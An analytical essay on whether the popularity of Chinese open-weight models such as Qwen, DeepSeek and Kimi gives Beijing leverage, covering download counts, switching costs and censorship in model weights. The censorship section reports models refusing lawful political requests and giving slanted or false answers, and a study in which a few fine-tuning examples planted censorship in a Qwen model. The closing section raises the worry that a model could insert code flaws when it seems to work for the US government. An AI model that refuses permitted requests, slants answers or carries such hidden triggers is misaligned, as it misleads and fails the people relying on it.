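# Do downloads of Chinese AI models give China geopolitical leverage? The sceptics' case and the replies

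## What do download counts measure, and what do analysts disagree about?

Several Chinese companies publish AI language models that anyone may download and run. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, releases the Qwen family, and the startups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models. American developers mostly sell access to their models instead of releasing them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best ones, although Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss) have published some. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model strong enough to cause the chipmaker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history. By that autumn Chinese models led American ones on several counts of downloads. Policy analysts disagree about whether this popularity gives Beijing any power over the people, companies and governments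 that use the models.

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its DigiChina project, calls a model open-weight if its weights are free to download, use and modify. This is a weaker standard than "open source" in the strict sense. Most developers keep their training data private, so users can run and alter a model without knowing what it learned from.

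People use such models in two main ways. With hosted access, they use the developer's app or programming interface (API), and the model runs on servers the developer controls. The developer can then read what they send, change the model overnight or cut off their access. With self-hosting, users copy the weights to hardware they own or rent and run the model there, so the developer can do none of these things. Some users pay a third company to run a Chinese model for them, which also removes the Chinese developer's control but leaves them dependent on the host. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples to change its behaviour), and a fine-tuned version that is published is called a derivative model.

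Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Meinhardt and colleagues expect many users to use the developers' apps and APIs instead of hosting the models themselves.

### Leverage, soft power and the sceptical argument

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold or change something the other side cannot easily replace. The supplier must be able to carry out the threat, and the user must face a high switching cost, which is the money, time and quality lost in replacing one model with another. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep users with a supplier they would otherwise leave. If a ministry ran its tax helpline on a foreign company's servers and had no second supplier lined up, the company could cut off the service and the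 ministry would face a high switching cost.

Soft power is influence through attraction, reputation and ideas, without threats or payment. If a student's homework assistant habitually described a border dispute in Beijing's terms, or an engineer came to think well of China after two years of building on Qwen, that would be soft power. Soft power and leverage can exist separately, since a locked-in customer may resent the supplier and an admirer may not depend on it.

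With those terms in place, the sceptical case runs as follows.

1. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them or alter them remotely.
2. Users can cheaply replace the model with another.
3. Users can remove the model's political limits.
4. So downloads alone give China little leverage or soft power.

This argument combines points that different analysts make separately. Meinhardt and colleagues make the first point. They also supply much of the third by citing investigations that found censorship fairly easy to remove. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for the second. It studies traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, and takes the fact that new models there gain users within weeks as a sign of "low switching friction". Neither group draws the argument's conclusion.

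The first premise is the safest because it is close to a description of what downloading is. But it covers only the copy a user already has, and it does not hold for hosted access. If either of the first two premises is true of a user, the downloaded model provides little leverage. A threat to withdraw the model is empty if the supplier cannot withdraw it, and weak if the user has a ready substitute.

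The third premise bears on soft power, and only on the part that comes from the model's answers. An engineer can still feel goodwill towards the makers of a free and useful tool, however much the model has been fine-tuned. And even if a political limit takes only a weekend to remove, it still affects everyone who doesn't bother to remove it.

The word "alone" in the conclusion also matters, because an AI service needs more than a model. It needs chips, a cloud to run on, software tools and applications, and the industry calls all these layers, including the model, the stack. Someone who thinks China will gain power by selling the other layers can consistently accept all four statements.

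### What the counts leave out

Most of the download statistics come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Two figures that seem to contradict each other, 17% and 44%, come from the same research project.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs, counting at most one download per user per day and excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Meinhardt and colleagues quote these figures as shares of all Hugging Face downloads in that year, but the figures exclude older models. In the all-time ranking in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which counts only each model's first year of downloads, the United States is still far ahead, with 27.5% to China's 6.3%.

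Most recent downloads are credited to neither country. Unaffiliated individuals account for 33.8% and international or online groups for 23.8%. Many of these uploaders repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them to run on an ordinary computer. One such group, lmstudio-community, accounts for 16.4% of all downloads. The ranking credits each download to whoever uploaded the file, so a repackaged Qwen model counts for the repackager. China's 17.1% share therefore probably understates how far Chinese-made models have spread, and the American figure has the same problem.

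The higher number comes from the public dashboard that accompanies the study. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported it as over 44% of downloads for "popular new models"; the underlying table shows China with 44.2% and the United States with 27.9% of 2025 downloads, again counting only models in their first year. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) explains the main difference. The public data include repeat downloads by the same user, some of them from people trying to push a model up the rankings. China's total is 58% larger than America's on the dashboard but 8% larger in the deduplicated data. The two periods do not match exactly, so repeats may not account for the whole difference, but a lead that is so much smaller in deduplicated data is weak evidence of dominance.

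Later counts put China further ahead, on looser definitions. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models had received 41% of the past year's downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 text-generating models and found that Chinese ones had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, or 56% of the total, against 723 million for American ones. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025. China's share is so high partly because the report assigns every tracked model to China, the United States or Europe, so it has no row for the unaffiliated uploaders who make up more than half of the other table. It also excludes image generators. This is arguably the more relevant count for a question about language models, but it does not show China's share of everything on the site.

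Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads, so much of the Chinese lead comes from one company. Any power that follows from these downloads would depend on Alibaba's commercial decisions.

Derivative models are somewhat better evidence of use than downloads, because someone has modified the original. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 came from Chinese base models. Lambert and Brand put the share at 70% by February 2026, nearly all of it Qwen, though their threshold for inclusion is low, at more than five lifetime downloads. These figures show that developers treat Qwen as their default starting point, which sounds like dependence, but also that they change Alibaba's models, as the third premise says users can.

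Hugging Face registers a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files, so download counts don't measure how much models are used. Automated testing systems request files constantly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests fetch OPT-125M, an old, tiny model that hardly anyone uses. Small models gain most from this kind of traffic, and they also dominate the totals. Models with under 10 billion parameters, or weights, make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as everything published by six competing organisations, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

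Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once, stores it and serves a million customers adds one to the count. Cloud companies also keep their own copies. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter by January but no comparable share of downloads. Lambert and Brand maintain that all the usage data they have correlate strongly with downloads. That seems right for broad trends, but it doesn't show who depends on which models.

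OpenRouter's figures measure use directly, in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, but the published shares have different denominators. Aubakirova and colleagues report that Chinese open models peaked at "nearly 30%" of all tokens in some weeks of 2025. Their average over the year to November 2025 was about 13.0%, compared with 13.7% for open models from elsewhere and around 70% for closed models from outside China. Lambert and Brand's figure of 72.7% for January 2026 is a share of open-model tokens only, and it covers only each month's ten most used open models.

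Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an analysis for the investment-research firm Sacra, puts Chinese open models at more than half of OpenRouter usage by mid-2026, up from "a small fraction" in March. Their share had been near 30% in some weeks the year before, so either it fell over the winter or the definitions differ, but the upward direction since March is clear enough. Revenue per token fell by about 60% over the same months, so Chinese models must account for much less than half of spending.

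OpenRouter's customers are also people who chose a service for picking among models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data for similar reasons, because its user base is limited and its usage tilts towards models that are hard to reach elsewhere. A token share also does not show whose servers ran the model. A Qwen model used through OpenRouter may be running in Hangzhou or in Virginia, and this is the most important thing to know when assessing leverage.

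Scientific papers provide a check that does not rely on either company's logs. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that 44.0% of this year's papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, and that Chinese models made up 60.5% of that open-weight use. Chinese open models were therefore used in roughly 27% of such papers, compared with 1.9% for Google's Gemma and 0.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. At least in research, Chinese models lead among open models, though closed models are still more common overall.

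### Governments choose differently

Geopolitical leverage is leverage over states, and the evidence on what states use looks quite unlike the download charts. Many governments now pursue sovereign AI, or AI that they control. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) breaks down an index of these efforts that Chavez compiled with Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The index lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, with data to January 2026. Of the 50 language-model projects, 40 disclose how they were built. Seventeen were built from scratch, 19 on somebody else's open weights, and 4 both ways.

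That leaves 23 projects with a disclosed base model. Some use more than one, making 36 uses in total. Llama accounts for 14, the French company Mistral's models for 7, Gemma for 6, Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper for 3. American companies supply the models for nearly two thirds of these uses and Alibaba for 14%. A ranking of government dependence based on Hugging Face downloads would have put Qwen first.

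Timing probably explains part of the difference. The index counts projects accumulated over several years, and Llama was the usual choice for much of that time. Before 2025 only one project in the index, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Qwen. During 2025 Qwen gained one more each quarter: two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates, a close partner of the United States whose K2-Think is a flagship reasoning model. Chavez estimates that if that pace held, about a quarter of new sovereign models could be built on Chinese weights by the end of 2027. The projection rests on four data points, and Chavez adds that the present total is "not a Chinese takeover". The index also counts a little-used pilot the same as a national service.

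### Who claims what

*Beyond DeepSeek* is the most useful single document in the dispute, partly because it doesn't take a side. It profiles four model families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) and finds more than a dozen Chinese developers in the field, with licences that have become more permissive. For example, Alibaba restricted some versions of Qwen2.5 to research, then released Qwen3 on terms that allow almost any use. According to the paper, adopters chose DeepSeek's models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough. Whether the developers will make money is uncertain; they hope free models will lead users to paid products. Beijing has encouraged open release, but DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and official backing could end.

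Meinhardt and colleagues argue that power over users depends on who controls the hardware and software that turn a model into a service, not on downloads or derivatives alone. For the same reason, open models do not free every user from the model's maker. A government that gets its open model through a foreign company's cloud may still face a long-term dependency, which grows with the share of the stack that comes bundled with the model. They say China could "perhaps" gain political influence when Chinese models run on Chinese-hosted infrastructure, but they also note that good free models can reduce the world's reliance on American APIs. They end by asking for data on real deployments, which is a reasonable request given the limits of the download counts.

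Graham Webster, one of the five, came closest to the sceptics in August 2026. Webster wrote that, for now, open models bring China "good vibes, exposure, and maybe still a path to revenue". People who build on Chinese technology might look more kindly on the country, and Qwen users might buy cloud services from Chinese companies. Cheap open models also undercut the prices of the big American companies, which hurts a rival without giving China power over any user. Webster did not list coercion among the benefits, but the aim was to explain why Beijing tolerates open releases, and leaving leverage out of that explanation is weaker than denying it exists.

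Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution emphasises adoption. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) said that China's adoption-focused strategy "is paying off", citing Hugging Face downloads, derivatives and Airbnb's reliance on Qwen for customer service. In his view, the shortage of strong American open models gives China an important channel for spreading its technology. In a July podcast, *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) described a contest over global power and influence that depends on who uses the models and how. Neither piece describes how the use of Qwen, by Airbnb or anyone else, would lead to a concession to Beijing. A sceptic could accept all of Chan's evidence and still hold to the fourth statement. Brookings attributes such pieces only to their authors.

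The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, has published work that supports both camps. Its paper on AI in developing countries, *An Open Door*, credits open models with "preventing vendor lock-in" but also warns that Chinese offerings bring dependence on Chinese systems and workers. The two statements are compatible because the first is about open models from anywhere and the second is about Chinese technology as a package.

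A July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment makes the boldest claim about leverage, presenting the worldwide deployment of AI as a race for "market share, technological influence, and political leverage". The leverage it describes is mostly physical. A country that has built its AI on one supplier's cloud and data centres needs new infrastructure, software and staff to leave, and the supplier can restrict computing power at will. The paper presents this mainly as a reason for Washington to export American systems. On soft power, it directly contradicts the sceptics, arguing that subtle design choices could tilt what users believe about China and the United States, even in models that they download and modify. It supports this with an analogy to TikTok but no measurements. Its most striking figure is that DeepSeek became the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets. Users of the app rely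 on a hosted service and do not have the model's weights, so the first premise does not apply to them.

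## How hard is it to leave a Chinese model?

Someone who self-hosts Qwen has the weights and any fine-tuned version on their own disks, and can keep the fine-tuning data in-house. If Alibaba turned hostile, ended all support, deleted its Hugging Face page and published nothing more, the model would work exactly as before. Even the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, whose *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) warns of growing dependence on Chinese AI, accepts that users can copy a weight file, run it on their own machines and keep it forever.

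When a supplier hosts a model, it can end the service. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super is a non-political American example. Nvidia released it in March 2026, both as downloadable weights and through an API. On the API's page, Nvidia told users that support would end on 2 October and that they should move to another model. Developers who relied on the API had to find a replacement within seven months of the model's release, while those who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

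A downloaded copy does not improve, though. In November Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen without weights, according to The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026). Qwen's *Collections* page listed a smaller Qwen4 model for download in early December, but the full flagship is available only on Alibaba's terms. People who run older Qwen models still have them, but will fall behind unless they accept the smaller releases or find a newer model elsewhere.

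### What replacement involves

In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, Ben Turtel states the second premise in its strongest form: "Lock-in doesn't exist here." He argues that choosing Android over iOS, or Linux over Windows, used to mean rewriting nearly everything, whereas language models all take in and return ordinary language, so the same prompt works on many of them. With a service like OpenRouter, a developer can often change models by editing one parameter.

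Turtel runs an AI start-up that trains on open-weight models. He admits in the essay that he has no expertise on China, but experience of building with the models probably matters more on this question. Describing a switch between models as a one-parameter change is fair for an application that sends plain questions to an unmodified model, but a fine-tuned model takes more work to replace.

Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how a Singaporean national programme adapts open models to Southeast Asian languages. The team first chose a base model and checked its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because a poor fit with the target languages affects every later step. It then fine-tuned the model. A team has to repeat this process for each new base, since the changes it made to one model's weights are useless in another's. It can reuse its training examples, which saves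 real work where good ones are scarce, as they are in many of the region's languages.

Prompts and tools may need adjusting even when the user stays with the same supplier. Qwen3.6, for example, does not support a command that Qwen3 users could type to turn off step-by-step reasoning, according to the documentation for AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*. Finally, the team has to test the new model. AI Singapore used English and regional benchmarks, specially generated test sets for Burmese and Khmer, and checks by native speakers.

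All this is still far less work than rewriting software for a new operating system, so Turtel's comparison holds. But his conclusion is too strong for an organisation that must retrain a model and answer for the model's mistakes.

### An illustration: a ministry's assistant

In a hypothetical case, a ministry answers public enquiries with a fine-tuned Qwen model on its own servers, and Alibaba cuts it off from all support and future releases. The ministry is planning for the next two years.

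It could switch now for $300,000. Four engineers would need three months, which at $15,000 a month each comes to $180,000. Computing would add $40,000 and testing $80,000. The old assistant would keep running in the meantime.

It could also stay on the old version. If newer models would have saved $50,000 of staff time in the first year and $150,000 in the second, staying costs $200,000 over the two years.

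Writing S for the cost of switching and A for the cost of staying:

loss from the cut-off ≤ min(S, A) = min($300,000, $200,000) = $200,000

The ministry might lose even less by waiting until its next planned upgrade to switch. It would have had to fine-tune and test a newer Qwen anyway, so its only loss would be the extra cost of changing model families. Either way, Alibaba should not be able to use the threat of a cut-off to win a concession that costs the ministry more than $200,000.

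Now suppose that the assistant runs on Alibaba's servers, which also hold the only copy of the fine-tuned model. After a cut-off, the ministry has no old version to keep using, so it must pay the $300,000 and go three months without an assistant. If extra call-centre staff cost $100,000 a month, it loses $600,000 in total, or three times as much. The ministry could reduce this loss by running the same base model on another company's servers, but only if the weights are public and it has kept its training examples.

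### Singapore's changes of base model

SEA-LION, AI Singapore's family of models, has changed its base model several times. It debuted in December 2023, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025). The table draws on the project's own documentation (AI Singapore's *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*) for versions 1 to 4, a team member's announcement (Montalan, 2026) for version 4.5, and a model catalogue (LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*) for version 5.

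| SEA-LION version | Base models |
|---|---|
| 1 | None; AI Singapore trained it from scratch |
| 2 | Llama 3 (Meta, US) |
| 3 and 3.5 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), Gemma 2 (Google, US) |
| 4 | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba, China), Apertus (Switzerland) |
| 4.5, May 2026 | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba), Gemma 4 (Google) |
| 5, November 2026 | Qwen (Alibaba), Nemotron (Nvidia, US), Gemma (Google) |

AI Singapore's stated reasons for choosing its base models are mostly technical. William Tjhi, its head of AI, says in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that Gemma's tokenizer handled the region's languages better than other tokenizers. The team later chose Gemma 3 for its broad language coverage, image processing and manageable size. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* gives similar reasons for the Qwen version of Sea-Lion: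 training data in 119 languages, better handling of Thai and Burmese scripts, and the ability to run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) is half right. AI Singapore did drop Llama from the main line of its SEA-LION models after version 3.5. But the first version 4 model was already based on Google's Gemma, which AI Singapore has kept using alongside Qwen. Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that Mark Pereira, the programme's head of partnerships, spoke early in 2026 of expanding a "multi-architectural strategy". The Sovereign AI Index dates SEA-LION's use of Qwen to the project's launch in 2023, about two years too early.

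Some later moves seem to have needed less training. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports using 200 billion tokens of English, regional-language and code data for version 3. For the Qwen model in version 4.5, the team relied on merging models and on distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one. The stronger model was another Qwen, so the distillation also depended on Alibaba.

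This is good evidence that a capable team can change base models repeatedly, but weaker evidence that a ministry with two engineers and a hostile supplier could. SEA-LION and a second model share a national programme's S$70 million budget, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). AI Singapore also chose when to move, and its new suppliers helped, Google with training infrastructure and Alibaba with technical support.

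Companies mix suppliers too. Alex Colville reports in The Wire China that engineers at Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up, prefer Anthropic's Claude for writing software. They use Qwen for characters in virtual worlds because they find that it gives the characters more personality than Meta's open models do. The company's chief executive estimates that half of Singapore's AI developers are testing both Chinese and Western models and that the other half use only Western ones.

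The US defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, according to Sharma. The deadline doesn't prove that removal was easy or that there was much to remove. Still, the contrast with telecoms hardware is large. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

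### Substitutes from outside China

Being able to switch easily is of little use without a good model to switch to. Tze Jin Shee, a machine-learning specialist at a Malaysian consultancy, told The Wire China, "We want the biggest model", and said that Western open-source developers had none to offer. The article compares DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion. The gap narrowed in late October, when the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Size is only a rough guide to quality, but an organisation that wants a very large model no longer has to choose a Chinese one.

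American mid-sized models have roughly caught up with Chinese ones. NVIDIA reports that its 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super matches or beats the accuracy of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5-122B on a range of tests and produces text up to 7.5 times as fast. In October the American start-up Reflection released Beam, which reportedly performs about as well on advanced reasoning as GLM-5.2, Z.ai's flagship open model (The Business Times, *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings*, 2026).

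In July the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) said was likely the best open-weight model, in an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Mistral's Large 4 has come out since, as has Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. The best closed American models are stronger than K3, which generally finished behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Someone leaving the best Chinese open model may therefore have to accept a weaker open model or move to a stronger closed one, which would bring back the risks of hosted access, this time with an American supplier.

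The supply of substitutes could also shrink. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes that Llama is the most common base for government projects, but that Meta has said its newer Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form. Turtel raises a deeper problem, though it is in tension with his own point about lock-in. Free Chinese models reduce what American companies can charge, which makes it harder to justify spending billions on new models, and they may push engineers towards fine-tuning models instead of building them. If this went on long enough, models would still be easy to swap, but there would be fewer good ones outside China. The releases by Amazon, Mistral and Reflection suggest that this hasn't happened yet.

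### Will tools and skills accumulate?

Sharma calls today's dependency "shallow" because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not locked in. The worry is that in later years, fine-tuned versions, software tools and trained engineers may build up around Chinese model families faster than users can move away from them. Southeast Asian developers now combine American and Chinese base models, and Sharma would take it as a warning if they quietly stopped.

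Much of what developers build up while working with one model family is also useful with others. AI Singapore's engineers have fine-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, and their datasets and tests remain useful whichever base they choose. In its documentation for the Qwen model in version 4.5, AI Singapore tells developers to run the model with vLLM, through an interface that follows OpenAI's format. An application written for that interface can call many other models with few changes.

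The ministry example also limits the objection. Tools and habits that suit only Qwen raise S, the cost of switching. If they raised it from $300,000 to $3 million, the ministry would still lose at most $200,000, because it could keep using its current model. A build-up of these tools and habits gives the supplier much more power if old models also become outdated quickly, because staying and switching are then both expensive. How quickly old models become outdated depends on how much better the next releases are.

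By Sharma's own test, the latest evidence is mixed. Version 4 of SEA-LION included large models built on both Qwen (32 billion parameters) and Gemma (27 billion). LLM Reference lists five models in version 5, and the three largest are built on Qwen. The Nemotron and Gemma versions have only 8 billion and 5.1 billion parameters. AI Singapore still uses several bases, but its most capable new models are all built on Qwen, a Chinese family. One project's line-up doesn't establish a trend, but this is the kind of change Sharma says to look for.

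### Models too large to self-host

Many users cannot run the most capable models on their own hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when heavily compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. McGuire told Froman that K3 has to run on advanced AI chips in the cloud, unlike earlier Chinese models that fitted on a laptop or desktop.

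The problem shrinks quickly as models get smaller. NVIDIA (2026) lists eight H100s as the minimum for Nemotron 3 Super, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen version of SEA-LION runs on one. Most downloads are of models smaller than that, so the objection applies to a minority of downloads, although these include the models a government might most want for difficult work.

Users without the hardware can also pay another company to run the model. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that he expected large platforms such as the American company Databricks to offer the model once the weights were out. But Sharma points out that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This qualifies the first premise, because although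 Moonshot cannot take the weights back, it can make it harder for a large company to sell access to them lawfully.

McGuire adds that American firms make almost all the chips suitable for K3. This weakens the case for Chinese leverage, because it gives Washington more control than Beijing over whether K3 runs abroad. McGuire wants the United States to use that control by barring American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models and banning the use of American AI chips to run them anywhere in the world. Under such rules, a foreign ministry could have a complete copy of K3 but struggle to find chips on which it could legally run it.

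## Do Chinese political limits travel with the model?

A ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers no longer needs Alibaba's permission to use it, but its copy may still describe Taiwan in Beijing's terms. The sceptics' third premise is that users can remove such limits. How easily they can do so depends partly on whether the limits are in the weights or the developer's app.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes China's 2023 regulations, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must pass a security assessment, make sure their training data is lawful, and screen and retrain models to prevent illegal content. Before offering a model to the Chinese public, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues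 that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded, says the filing includes the company's rules for vetting data and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, counts 611 services and 306 apps that had registered by November 2025.

The choice of training data and later training that rewards some answers over others both change the model's weights, so their effects are in every copy. Downloaded copies don't include filters on the company's app or API, because those run on the company's servers.

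DeepSeek has censored answers both through its online service and in the model's weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) recorded that DeepSeek's API answered some questions only with the error message "Content Exists Risk". Someone running their own copy would not see that message, but *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 also censors when run privately. The study collected 10,030 English questions that R1 would not answer properly, leaving out any that one of three American models treated as harmful. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of cases, and otherwise gave a stock reply favourable to China. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* states that DeepSeek's censorship applies mainly to its official app and website, which understates how much of it is in R1's weights.

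When downloaded, Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused only 13 of the same questions, although Alibaba's web version was much stricter. Colville and colleagues found, however, that the downloadable version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 kept close to official positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The version on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers to some of these questions but stopped partway through answering others and refused. Self-hosting therefore doesn't reliably give users a freer model.

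### How strong are the limits?

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports and the subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

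DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, and a model's origin mattered more than the language of the question. These results suggest that Chinese-language training data does not fully explain the gap and that companies limit their models deliberately. But the study is observational, and seven of its nine models date from 2023.

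In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by asking for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request was about Beijing and Shanghai than when it was about Washington and Atlanta or two invented cities. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the rest of the request stayed the same.

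The broader comparison is less conclusive. The refusal gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. But with only four models from each country, a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.243).

Refusals are the easiest limits to count. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish refusals from "soft censorship", in which a model answers but omits or plays down something important. The audit in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese. ChinaFile reports that R1 gave no answer at all on fewer than 2% of the topics, but that more than 11% of its answers did not match the question or R1's own written reasoning. Pan and Xu's refusal rate for DeepSeek is far higher, partly because they also counted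 replies in which a model said it could not answer.

### What removal leaves behind

A developer can change a model's political answers by fine-tuning it on sensitive questions paired with the kind of answers the developer wants. This adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. It works best where the model learned the facts from its original training text but was later trained to withhold them.

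Naseh and colleagues ran the process in the other direction and showed how few examples it can take. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and used it to fine-tune a small Qwen model. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. It also began giving censored answers on other Chinese political topics.

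The best-known attempt to remove these limits is R1 1776, which the American AI company Perplexity released within weeks of R1. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained R1 further on them. Naseh and colleagues then tested R1 1776 and several other models on their full set of questions.

| Model | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
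|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, because the researchers selected questions that it censored |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 0.13%, counting only clear refusals |
| R1 1776 (Perplexity) | 0% |

By this measure the removal was complete. Perplexity also reported that R1 1776 kept R1's reasoning ability, but Naseh and colleagues found signs that its answers had become less accurate. They got the original R1 to answer 600 of the questions and asked two OpenAI models to compare its answers with R1 1776's. GPT-4.1 rated the original's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and o3 62.5%. R1 1776 once wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

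This is modest evidence of damage, because the judges were AI models, the researchers were comparing Perplexity's method with one of their own, and a preference between two answers doesn't show how many errors either contains. Still, a model that never refuses can give wrong answers, and someone who downloads it to avoid propaganda may not check them.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues say that retraining a model of that size is beyond an academic budget. But once one company has retrained it and published the result, anyone can download it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes another group that edited or compressed R1's weights to remove the parameters most associated with censorship, and reported little loss on standard tests. The larger burden is probably that someone has to repeat the work for each new release.

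Slanted answers seem to survive more often than refusals. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese weights by developers elsewhere, and found official Chinese messaging in some answers from every company's models. They report that this messaging persisted even in versions of DeepSeek that other developers had "uncensored".

One of their cases is Abeja, a Japanese company that builds on Qwen2.5 with government grants. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its model listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and in one reply wrote that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. The model acknowledged Japan's control of the disputed Senkaku Islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but called them Chinese territory since ancient times when the question added the Chinese name.

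The researchers asked each question about three times and reported no overall rates, so their work shows that slant can survive but not how often. Abeja's work is also a weak test of whether slant can be removed, because the company was building small models for factories and offices and may never have looked for political slant.

Switching to an American model may not remove all of the bias either. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers found both GPT-4o and Claude Opus friendlier to Beijing when questioned in Chinese than in English.

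### Can anyone confirm that a slant is gone?

Chris McGuire of the CFR told Froman that users cannot know whether fine-tuning has removed an unwanted behaviour, because it is "virtually impossible" to tell from the weights how a model will behave. McGuire was talking about security flaws that a Chinese model might insert into code when it appears to be working for the US government. Political slant is easier to check, since anyone can ask the model about the Senkaku Islands and read the answer.

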